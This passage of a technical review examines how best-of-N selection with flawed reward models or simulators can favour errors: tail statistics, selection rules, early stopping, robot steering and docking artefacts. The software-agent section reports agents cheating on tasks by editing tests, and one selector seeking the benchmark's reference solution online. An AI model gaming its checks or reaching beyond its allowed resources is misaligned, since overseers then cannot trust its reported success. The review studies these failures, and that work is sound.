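The small model's scores for random strings looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's scores for Llama's texts. For Llama's texts, the Hill plot never settled and the exponential quantile plot bent downward. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to interpret. The quantile plot had an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, and the Hill plot stayed near 0.20 over part of its range. Hill plots usually show the reciprocal of the tail index, so 0.20 would mean an index of 5. But normal errors centred at zero would give 0.29 from the top 10% and 0.13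 from the top 1%, so staying near 0.20 over a limited range isn't much evidence of a power law.

They also searched for strings that Starling would score very highly, but the best one they found had only a modest score and was extraordinarily unlikely to come from Llama. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama, but its average score would hardly rise. The paper reports a gain of 0.02571, but its formula, 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), gives about 0.019. The reported number is what a plus sign would give, so Llama's average score may have been negative. With the same KL divergence, a policy could instead restrict itself to the top 1 in 630,000 of Llama's outputs.

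Kwa and colleagues concluded that the scores were consistent with light tails, which they took as strong evidence of light-tailed errors. They noted that a heavy-tailed value and a heavy-tailed error could sum to a light-tailed score, but thought this unlikely. If true value has a lower limit, a light upper tail in the scores rules out a heavy upper tail in the error, even if error and value are dependent. For example, if no option is worth less than 0, then X = S − V is never larger than S, so large overratings can't be more common than large scores.

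The measurements have other limits. There are more than 10^2000 possible token sequences, so the search couldn't rule out that some have enormous scores. The 16,000 texts also began with different random tokens, whereas best-of-N compares answers to a single prompt. Pooling prompts can change the apparent tail, because a mixture of normal distributions with different spreads has more extreme values than a single normal distribution with the same overall spread.

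### Newer reward models

Yano and colleagues fitted several kinds of curve to the scores from six newer reward models, separately for each maths problem. The table gives the share of problems on which each curve passed a goodness-of-fit test, using only the four Skywork models' scores for wrong answers.

| Reward model | Normal | Student-t | Skewed normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama-3.1-8B | 45% | 48% | 67% |
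| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 9% | 9% | 41% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 20% | 21% | 55% |
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 23% | 27% | 43% |

Student-t curves, which can have power-law tails, fitted the scores hardly better than normal curves did. Allowing skew helped much more. A skewed curve with heavy tails passed slightly less often than the skewed normal for all four models. So these scores differ from a normal distribution mainly in being asymmetric.

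This agrees with the 2024 result, but a test of the whole distribution depends mostly on ordinary scores, so a problem confined to the top 0.1% would barely change its result.

### When "heavy tail" means a crowd near the maximum

*Best-of-Tails*, published in March 2026 by researchers at JPMorganChase, uses the Hill estimator to choose a selection rule for each prompt. It assumes that scores have a known maximum and rescales them so that this maximum is 1. It then applies the estimator to the reciprocal of each score's gap to the maximum, which gives

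κ = (1/K) · Σ ln[(1 − r_(K+1)) / (1 − r_i)], summed over i = 1 to K,

where r_1 is the highest rescaled score, r_2 the next, and so on. K is about √N.

A large κ means that many answers score close to the maximum. Under the paper's model, the share of answers within a distance g of the maximum is g^(1/κ). If the maximum is 1, 79% of answers score above 0.9 when κ = 10, but only one in ten billion does when κ = 0.1. The paper calls the large-κ case heavy-tailed, although it need not involve any rare, enormous errors. The two meanings of "heavy-tailed" can lead to opposite conclusions, as two lists of four scores show when the maximum is 100 and K is 3.

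| Scores | Ordinary Hill estimate of 1/a | κ in *Best-of-Tails* |
|---|---|---|
| 95, 90, 80, 60 | 0.38 | 1.39 |
| 50, 3, 2, 1 | 1.90 | 0.24 |

The ordinary estimate is much higher for the list with one extreme score, and κ is much higher for the list with several good scores.

The rule turns κ into a number α between 1 and 2,

α = 1 + κ / (κ + κ₀),

and picks each answer with probability proportional to

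[1 + (α − 1) · r / T]^(1/(α − 1)),

where r is the rescaled score and T is a temperature. Near α = 1 these are the exponential weights of soft best-of-N, and at α = 2 they grow linearly with the score. So the rule becomes more cautious when more answers crowd near the maximum.

In the main tests, κ₀ is the median of κ over all prompts. A prompt with the median κ gets α = 1.5, so about half of the prompts get a higher α and half get a lower one, regardless of how good the reward model is. The rule can therefore adjust α for differences between prompts, but not for a reward model that is unreliable on all of them.

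The argument for becoming more cautious rests on an upper bound on how much true value a rule loses. This bound is higher for exponential weights when κ is large and higher for linear weights when κ is small. But at a fixed temperature, the difference between the two rules' bounds shrinks toward zero as 1/κ when κ grows large and as κ³ when κ approaches zero. The choice of weights matters little when nearly every answer scores close to the maximum.

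The experiments used three question-answering benchmarks, three small language models and four reward models, with up to 1,024 draws. Best-of-N and exponential weights often improved at first and then got worse, while linear weights levelled off early. The adaptive rule did better than all of them in some combinations of benchmark, language model and reward model, such as Mistral-7B with one reward model on competition maths, but in others it only matched best-of-N or came close to the linear rule. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended instructions, where a separate reward model's score stood in for true value. κ also varied widely between AlpacaFarm prompts, which gives some support for adapting the rule to each prompt.

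These results show that the adaptive rule can work well, but they don't establish that κ measures the risk of large errors. It may instead reflect another difference between prompts, such as their difficulty.

The estimate of κ can be very noisy below about 50 draws, which the paper lists as a weakness. At 50 draws K is about 7, so the standard error is 38% of κ, compared with 18% at 1,024 draws. The rule is affected less than the estimate. If the true κ equals κ₀, a 38% error moves α from 1.5 to about 1.4 or 1.6. Scores that form several clusters are probably a bigger problem. According to the paper, they can distort the estimate, and a group of exploits with similar high scores would form such a cluster.

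### Stopping early without labels

Yano and colleagues' stopping rule estimates the turnover scale N* from the scores alone. It starts after 32 draws and works as follows.

1. Fit two normal curves to the scores so far. Treat the curve with the higher mean as the right answers and the other as the wrong answers.
2. If the lower curve is no wider than the higher one, keep drawing.
3. Otherwise compute N* from the two curves' means and standard deviations. Stop if it is no larger than the number of draws so far, and keep the highest-scored answer.

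The rule depends on right answers having the higher average score, as they did in 89% of Yano and colleagues' cases. When wrong answers have both the higher average and the larger spread, a correct fit never triggers the rule, so the result is ordinary best-of-N. Stopping early is harmful in the remaining 1.4% of cases, where accuracy would eventually recover with more draws.

Yano and colleagues suggest requiring a gap of at least 1 between the two means before stopping. This cuts the harmful cases to 0.4% and still allows stopping in 57% of all cases, down from 71%. But a gap of 1 doesn't mean the same thing for every reward model. On one set of maths answers, the average scores of right and wrong answers differed by about 0.9 under one reward model and by 7 under another.

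These percentages, which come from labelled answers, measure how often right answers score higher on average, but not how often the two fitted curves correspond to right and wrong answers. The fit could split the scores by format or length instead. If all the scores come from one group with a long lower tail, the best fit is likely to be a narrow curve at high scores and a wide one at low scores, which is the pattern that lets the rule stop. The rule could then stop even if every answer were right.

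The table gives accuracy with a limit of 8,192 draws. The falling problems are, as before, those picked because best-of-N's accuracy declined on them.

| Reward model | All problems: without / with the rule | Falling problems: without / with the rule | Draws saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% / 37.3% | 3.7% / 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 37.5% / 37.6% | 17.9% / 20.0% | 21% |
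| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 39.5% / 39.4% | 4.9% / 8.6% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 34.3% / 35.0% | 5.7% / 11.6% | 32% |

The rule is useful for saving draws, cutting between a fifth and a third of them with almost no loss in overall accuracy, but it protects only weakly against bad top scores. On the problems where accuracy falls with more draws, accuracy was between 16% and 25% at 32 draws, and most of the decline beyond that point still happened with the rule in place.

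### The same scores can mean opposite things

A score is the sum of an option's true value and an error, and the scores alone can't show which of the two has the heavy tail. Suppose one scorer has normal true values and power-law errors with a tail index of 2, and a second scorer has the same two distributions swapped. If value and error are independent for both scorers, their scores have exactly the same distribution. As scores rise, the first scorer's top options eventually become no better than a random pick, while the second's are worth nearly as much as their scores. Discarding the top is right for the first scorer but throws away the most valuable options for the second, and no number of scores could distinguish the two cases.

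When true value and error both have power-law tails, the tail index of the scores is the smaller of their two indices. If the goal is the highest average value, discarding extreme scores helps only when the tail index of true value exceeds that of the error by more than 1. An estimated index of 2 for the scores could mean 4 for value and 2 for error, which favours discarding extreme scores, or 2 for value and 4 for error, which favours keeping them.

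When true value is bounded, the tail of the scores is the tail of the error. If every answer is worth 0 or 1, for example, an answer with score S has an error of S or S − 1, so a very high score always means a very large error. But we still can't tell from the scores which answers receive the large errors. In the Student-t example, about 1% of answers score above 5. Those answers could all be right or all be wrong with exactly the same scores, but best-of-1,000 would almost always pick a right answer in the first case and almost never in the second.

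Gui and colleagues point out that when answers are either right or wrong, the value curve depends on the ratio of right to wrong answers at each score. The distribution of scores doesn't determine that ratio, which also explains why a measure of the spread of the top scores predicted failures poorly in the group's tests on real reward models.

### Bounded scores and rare flaws

Strictly speaking, no real reward model has a heavy-tailed score distribution. A language model with a limited output length can produce only finitely many texts, so their scores have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its actual range.

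This technicality gives little protection. A ceiling of 1,000 on the Student-t errors with 3 degrees of freedom would affect only about one error in 900 million, so someone drawing a few thousand answers would see the same decline as before. A ceiling matters if it is low enough for ordinary draws to reach it.

Rare flaws are a more practical worry. If a share δ of outputs have badly wrong scores, a sample of n outputs contains none of them with probability (1 − δ)^n, which is about e^(−nδ). A flaw that affects one output in 100,000 would be missing from a sample of 16,000 about 85% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one example requires a sample of about 3/δ outputs, which is 300,000 for this flaw.

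One score from the tail isn't enough to estimate its shape. In the earlier mixture, where 99% of errors were normal and 1% were Student-t, the heavy-tailed errors dominated only at scores above about 6, which one answer in 16,000 reached. Estimating the tail index to within 20% takes about 25 such scores, or about 400,000 answers. A Hill plot of a few thousand scores would look like that of a scorer with normal errors, plus a few stray points.

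Best-of-N is equally slow to reach the flaw. The N · δ limit given earlier implies that a flaw confined to the top share δ makes almost no difference until N approaches 1/δ. A flaw in the top millionth is therefore negligible for someone who draws 100 answers, but not for someone who draws ten million.

### No finite pool rules out a later fall

Gui and colleagues prove this, and their theorem holds even if someone has checked the true value of every answer in the pool. For any bounded value curve Q, pool size M and positive tolerance γ, there is another value curve whose best-of-N averages stay within γ of Q's for every N up to M, but eventually return to the average of a random pick as N grows.

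Let R be the range of possible true values, and choose a share δ no larger than γ / (M · R). The new curve matches the original below the top share δ. Inside that share, it equals a constant, the average of Q over the rest of the curve. The average over all options under the new curve is also that constant. For N up to M, the results under the two curves differ by at most N · δ · R, which is at most γ. As N grows without limit, the winner almost always comes from the top share δ, so its average true value under the new curve approaches that of a random pick.

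δ is one in a million when answers are worth 0 or 1, the pool is 10,000 and the tolerance is one percentage point. A scorer with a flaw that small would perform within one point of a perfect-looking scorer at every N up to 10,000, but its choices would be no better than random with ten million draws.

If we instead fill the top share with the best possible value, the curve matches a declining one up to M draws and then rises to the maximum. A pool therefore can't rule out a later recovery either. Assumptions about the error, such as independence and a normal tail, can rule out these possibilities, but the pool can't confirm those assumptions beyond the range it covers.

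Gui and colleagues advise against extrapolating a rising best-of-N curve beyond the size of the pool. This restricts someone who tests on 1,000 answers per prompt and then deploys with 100,000. It is much less of a problem for someone who will never draw more than 100 answers, because they can measure best-of-100 on a labelled pool without estimating the tail.

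## Are the top-scored outputs of real reward models mostly errors?

Where someone has checked, the top-scored outputs mostly aren't errors. Gui and colleagues compared 13 reward models on five tasks whose answers a computer could mark right or wrong. In 59 of the 65 pairings of task and reward model, the highest-scored eighth of the answers were right at least as often as the answers overall. The other six pairings all involved writing code.

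Whether to discard the top-scored answers depends more on how they compare with the average answer than on whether most of them are right. On a hard task, four in five of them can be wrong and they can still be the best ones to choose from, if the other answers are wrong even more often.

### Estimating the tail excess

Judging whether the top-scored options are good requires labelled outcomes as well as scores. The *tail excess* is the average true value of the top-scored share of options minus the average true value of all options. If it is negative, a random pick from the top is worse on average than a random pick from all options.

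Gui and colleagues had 32 answers to each prompt, so the top eighth was four answers. If 12 of the 32 are right but only one of the top four is, the excess for that prompt is 25% − 37.5% = −12.5 percentage points. The tail excess for the task is the average of this excess over all prompts.

The same 32 labelled answers also show how well best-of-N works for every N up to 32, with no new draws. Rank the answers from 1 (lowest score) to 32 (highest). If someone takes N of them at random, the answer ranked j has the highest score among those N with probability

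C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(32, N),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Weighting each answer's true value by this probability gives the exact average for best-of-N on that pool.

A negative tail excess suggests capping N at a smaller number. But the optimizer's curse applies here too, so the best of eight caps will look better than it is. Gui and colleagues therefore split the prompts into two halves. If the tail excess was negative on one half, they chose whichever cap of 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 24 or 32 draws gave the highest accuracy on that half. Otherwise they kept 32. They then measured the chosen cap's gain over best-of-32 on the other half, and repeated the procedure with the halves swapped.

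### Six failures out of 65

The answers came from PPE, a public collection with about 500 prompts for each of five tasks: competition maths, graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions, instruction following and short Python programs (MBPP+). Four language models from 2024 wrote the answers: Llama 3 8B, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini.

The six reward models with a negative tail excess on MBPP+ are listed below. The fall is the drop in the share of correct programs from the best N to 32 draws.

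| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Tail excess, top eighth | Best N | Fall by N = 32 | Gain from the cap on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 | 0.171 |
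| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 | 0.076 |

Eurus is the only reward model with a statistically supported rise and then fall. For Starling, both InternLM2 models and Nemotron, a single draw worked best, which means picking at random and ignoring the reward model. The cap's gains for Skywork and InternLM2-1.8B could be due to chance once we account for the number of pairings tested.

A heavy-tailed error that is independent of true value can't explain the worst of these results. Such an error could make the top-scored output no better than average, but not worse, and the program Starling scored highest out of 32 was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than a random one. Starling's errors must therefore depend on whether the program is correct. The same model's scores looked light-tailed when Kwa and colleagues examined them, but they used chat responses and random strings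 rather than programs, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Together, the results still fit Kwa and colleagues' suspicion that dependence does more damage than heavy tails.

These reward models also made errors far below the top scores. Four of the six ranked fewer than half of all pairs correctly, which is worse than chance. Discarding a few top programs wouldn't fix a reward model that tends to rank wrong programs above right ones throughout the list.

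The wrong programs in the top eighth looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and slightly more likely to run without a syntax error, define the requested function and include a description of what it does. They were also 13 percentage points more likely to come with explanatory text outside the code, but 13 points less likely to contain examples or checks. Gui and colleagues present these differences only as descriptions because they didn't test whether any of the features raised the score.

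The failures also depended on which base policy wrote the programs. Eurus had a tail excess of +0.130 on programs by Llama 3 8B but −0.127 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku, where accuracy fell by 0.178 between its best N and 32 draws. For the other five reward models, tail excess also changed sign between base policies. A reward model that passes the check with one base policy can fail it with another, so someone who switches to a newer language model would have to repeat the check.

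The count of six depends slightly on how many answers count as the top. With only the top two answers per prompt, a seventh pairing, on GPQA, turns negative. With the top eight, Eurus moves just above zero. These results come from 32 answers per prompt, so they don't show what happens at 1,000 draws.

### A maths failure that came with a change of format

In another test with larger pools, Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, write 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems (MATH-500) and 1,319 grade-school problems (GSM8K). Four reward models scored every answer twice, once with the question and once without it. The only statistically supported fall was for Tulu-3 8B on MATH-500, when it scored answers without the question.

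The input to a reward model is a conversation with a user's turn and an assistant's turn. The version without the question also moved the answer into the user's turn, so its result alone doesn't establish that a reward model needs the question. Gui and colleagues therefore added two controls that kept the answer in the assistant's turn. One replaced the question with a note that it was missing, and the other replaced it with the question from a different problem.

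| What Tulu-3 8B scored | Pairs ranked correctly | Tail excess, top 1% | Best N | Fall by N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74.1% | +0.054 | 64 | 0.005 |
| Answer alone, in the user's turn | 58.1% | −0.031 | 4 | 0.060 |
| Answer, question masked | 69.8% | +0.049 | 96 | 0.008 |
| Answer, wrong question | 61.3% | +0.023 | 16 | 0.010 |

Only the fall of 0.060 is distinguishable from zero. Hiding the question in the normal format did almost no harm, so the missing question can't fully explain the failure. The unusual format probably accounts for much of it. Using a reward model with a format it wasn't trained on could accidentally cause a similar failure.

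Testing every N instead of a short list puts the best number of draws at 3, which means that value starts to fall as the score rises near the 75th percentile. Fixing this by trimming would have required discarding roughly the top-scored quarter of the answers. Trimming 1% would have removed only a small part of the problem.

The top-scored answers also differed from those in the code failures. They were shorter than the rest, contained fewer equations and were less likely to state a final answer in the required form, so a simple rule against long answers would have missed them.

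### Which warning signs work?

The split-half test gives 130 cases, two for each pairing. In nine of them, eight on MBPP+ and one on GPQA, the chosen cap reliably improved accuracy on the other half. Gui and colleagues asked which measurements would have identified those nine in advance.

Each measurement's *AUC* is the chance that it gives a stronger warning for a random case where the cap helped than for a random case where it didn't. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1. Tail excess reached 0.983, and ordinary rank accuracy, the share of pairs that the reward model orders correctly, reached 0.972. The spread of the top scores, which needs no labels, got 0.355 with a margin of error that includes 0.5, so it was not measurably better than guessing.

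The gap between 0.983 and 0.972 is well within the margin of error. On these data, refusing to use reward models with poor rank accuracy on code would have avoided nearly the same failures. Tail excess would have a clear advantage with a reward model that ranks most answers well but fails at the very top. Such a model is easy to simulate, but none of the six was like that.

Rank accuracy can still be misleading. When the question was left out, Tulu ranked only 56.9% of pairs correctly on GSM8K, slightly fewer than on MATH-500, yet accuracy on GSM8K fell by a negligible 0.002 after its peak. Rank accuracy alone wouldn't have shown that MATH-500 was the problem.

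To check the method, Gui and colleagues also ran a deliberately crude scorer based on an answer's wordiness. Its tail excess was negative on all five tasks, so the method detects failures outside code when they exist.

### A cap on N is not a cut

On the six bad pairings, the cap raised accuracy by an average of 0.0924 over best-of-32. Soft selection with exponential weights on ranks, tuned on the same halves of the data, raised it by 0.0916. Over all 65 pairings, the cap gained 0.0085 and soft selection gained 0.0068, and the difference between the two rules could be due to chance.

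The near tie is less surprising because more than four fifths of the cap's total gain on the six pairings came from the four reward models whose best N was 1, which leaves the reward model unused. Soft selection can do the same by giving every answer equal weight. So the comparison mostly shows that both rules can be tuned to stop using a bad reward model.

Gui and colleagues did not test trimming, and no published experiment appears to have discarded a learned reward model's highest-scored outputs and measured the best remaining one. In the closest test, Khalaf and colleagues deliberately corrupted the top 5% to 20% of scores and compared best-of-N with softer selection rules. Researchers have mostly studied other remedies, such as combining several reward models, which Yu and colleagues describe as expensive and only partly effective.

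The cap results give a lower bound on what trimming could gain, because some cut always does at least as well as a smaller N. Eurus did 0.059 better with two draws than with 32, so the best cut, chosen with hindsight, would have gained at least that much. It is unknown whether a cut chosen on half of the prompts would work on the other half, but anyone with the PPE data could test this by replacing the list of caps with a list of cuts.

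### Robots guided by a flawed simulator

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, studied the same problem in simulated robots. A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into short sequences of movements, proposed up to 75 sequences at a time. A physics simulator predicted what each sequence would do over the next five control steps and scored it for safety and progress. The robot then carried out the highest-scoring sequence.

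The researchers added errors to the simulator that did the scoring but left the simulated world unchanged, so they could rescore every chosen action accurately. One error shifted the predicted positions of objects by about 10 cm. The other two made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. They tested 60 task cases with ten attempts each.

| | Safe completion | Attempts with a safety violation |
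|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| 75 candidates, flawed simulators | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| 75 candidates, accurate simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Across all the cases, more candidates still helped a little even with a flawed simulator, but most of the safety benefit disappeared. Results on some tasks got worse. In the hardest tasks with simulated human hands nearby, when the simulated arm was too responsive, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues picked this group after seeing the results, which exaggerates such drops. A larger set of attempts at the same tasks, including the original ones, showed a similar drop, from 77% to 64%.

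Filtering for safety first didn't remove the problem. When the researchers kept only candidates that the simulator predicted to be safe, the number of decisions where the chosen action was actually unsafe rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. The count for five candidates leaves out 268 decisions where the filter found nothing safe, so some or all of the rise could come from decisions where a larger batch finally contained an action that wrongly looked safe. Even then, the rise would come from simulator errors, which are more likely to appear in a larger batch.

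With 75 candidates, soft selection using exponential weights modestly raised safe completion, from 48.7% to 53.0% for the weak arm, from 47.8% to 52.2% for the strong arm and from 44.5% to 45.8% for the position errors. Each type of error needed a different temperature, and these results come from the better settings among the four tried. With 600 attempts per setting, a gain of about four points is one and a half standard errors if the attempts are independent.

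Both larger results also beat the 49.8% that hard selection reached with the accurate simulator. This may be luck, or the accurate score may itself have been an imperfect proxy, since it covered only five steps of tasks that could last 200. As with the reward models, nobody tried discarding the top few candidates.

### Software agents: little exploitation, and no growth

The evidence from software agents is more reassuring, though it covers much smaller batches. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had one language model propose four or eight actions at every turn of a task and a second, stronger model choose which to carry out. They ran each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 four times.

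With the smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, proposing the actions, the share of successful attempts rose from 47.5% to 52.8% with four candidates and 55.2% with eight. With the larger K2-Horizon-375B, it rose from 73.3% to 77.9% with four candidates, then fell to 76.7% with eight.

A selector that picks attempts by apparent progress might favour cheating, such as editing the tests. To check this, another language model examined all 2,300 successful attempts, with access to the task files and the full record of the agent's actions. It found cheating in 17. The rate was 0.9% without selection and 0.7% with it, and the number of cases fell from nine with four candidates to four with eight candidates.

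In one of the 17, the task was ambiguous, and the selector itself chose an action that tried to reach the benchmark's online code, reasoning that the expected answer was probably there. Over the next few turns it kept choosing actions that led to the reference solution.

This study can't show what happens at the top of a long ranking. The selector compared the candidates as a list without giving them numeric scores, so there was no score tail to measure. A flaw that affects one action in 1,000 would rarely appear among eight candidates, although an agent that makes 35 such choices in a row is more likely to encounter it. Bhandari and colleagues used selectors that were better at these tasks than the models proposing the actions, and a weaker selector might be easier to exploit.

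### Billions of molecules

Drug discovery is a clear case where many of the top-ranked options are errors, and it ranks far more options than anyone draws from a language model. In *molecular docking*, a program fits a model of each molecule into a protein's binding site and scores how well it should bind. Researchers then make and test the few hundred with the best scores. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* puts the number of molecules that can be ordered from catalogues at close to 100 billion.

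Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, docked up to 1.7 billion molecules against three proteins. The scores of the top 5,000 molecules improved by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in library size, but the single best score improved faster than that in the largest libraries. On inspection, the molecules at the very top scored well because of gaps in the scoring method, involving for example strained shapes or misplaced hydrogen atoms, rather than because they fit unusually well.

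For one protein, the sigma-2 receptor, over 98% of the top 100 molecules out of 1.3 billion had this hydrogen error. Such errors almost disappeared beyond the top 100,000. The top 100,000 are about one molecule in 13,000, so someone who docked 100 random molecules would pick one of them less than 1% of the time and would probably never discover the errors there.

The researchers illustrate the effect of library size with an artefact rate of one in 100,000. A library of a million molecules then contains ten artefacts, which take up a tenth of the top 100. A library of a billion contains 10,000 artefacts, which fill the top 100. Fixing the scoring method helps once someone has noticed a particular artefact, but artefacts are too rare to show up in small trial runs and differ from one protein to another.

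Their suggested remedy is close to trimming. Researchers would test 20 molecules from each of five bands (ranks 1 to 100, 101 to 1,000, and so on down to a million) instead of the top 100. In simulations with large libraries, this lowered the share of chosen molecules that were artefacts from 100% to between 25% and 50%. It still takes 20 molecules from the top 100, the worst part of the list. For the sigma-2 receptor, skipping the first 100,000 molecules would have avoided nearly all the artefacts.

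Such a deep cut could sacrifice little here because the chance of binding changes little with score just below the artefacts. Earlier laboratory tests of about 500 molecules for each of two proteins, including sigma-2, had found that the chance of binding levels off once the score is good enough. In a library of a billion, hundreds of thousands of molecules can score that well. But Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet only simulated the spreading strategy, so their work isn't a laboratory test of discarding the top either.

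Other docking results show that discarding the top-scored molecules could lose good ones. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* includes data on 1,293 high-ranking molecules that researchers tested against AmpC, a bacterial enzyme. Of these, 247 (19%) worked. Yet 76.5% of the time, a molecule that worked had a better docking score than one that didn't, so the score was still a good guide to which ones to keep. In *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, a search of 2.6 billion molecules, the share that bound the target also kept rising as scores improved.

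A second scoring method can filter out the artefacts while keeping the good molecules. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) rescored top-ranked molecules with slower calculations based on different physics. In tests on past results for nine proteins, this lowered the ranks of high-ranking molecules that didn't bind and had relatively little effect on those that did. Rescoring takes more computing time per molecule, but only the top-ranked molecules need it.
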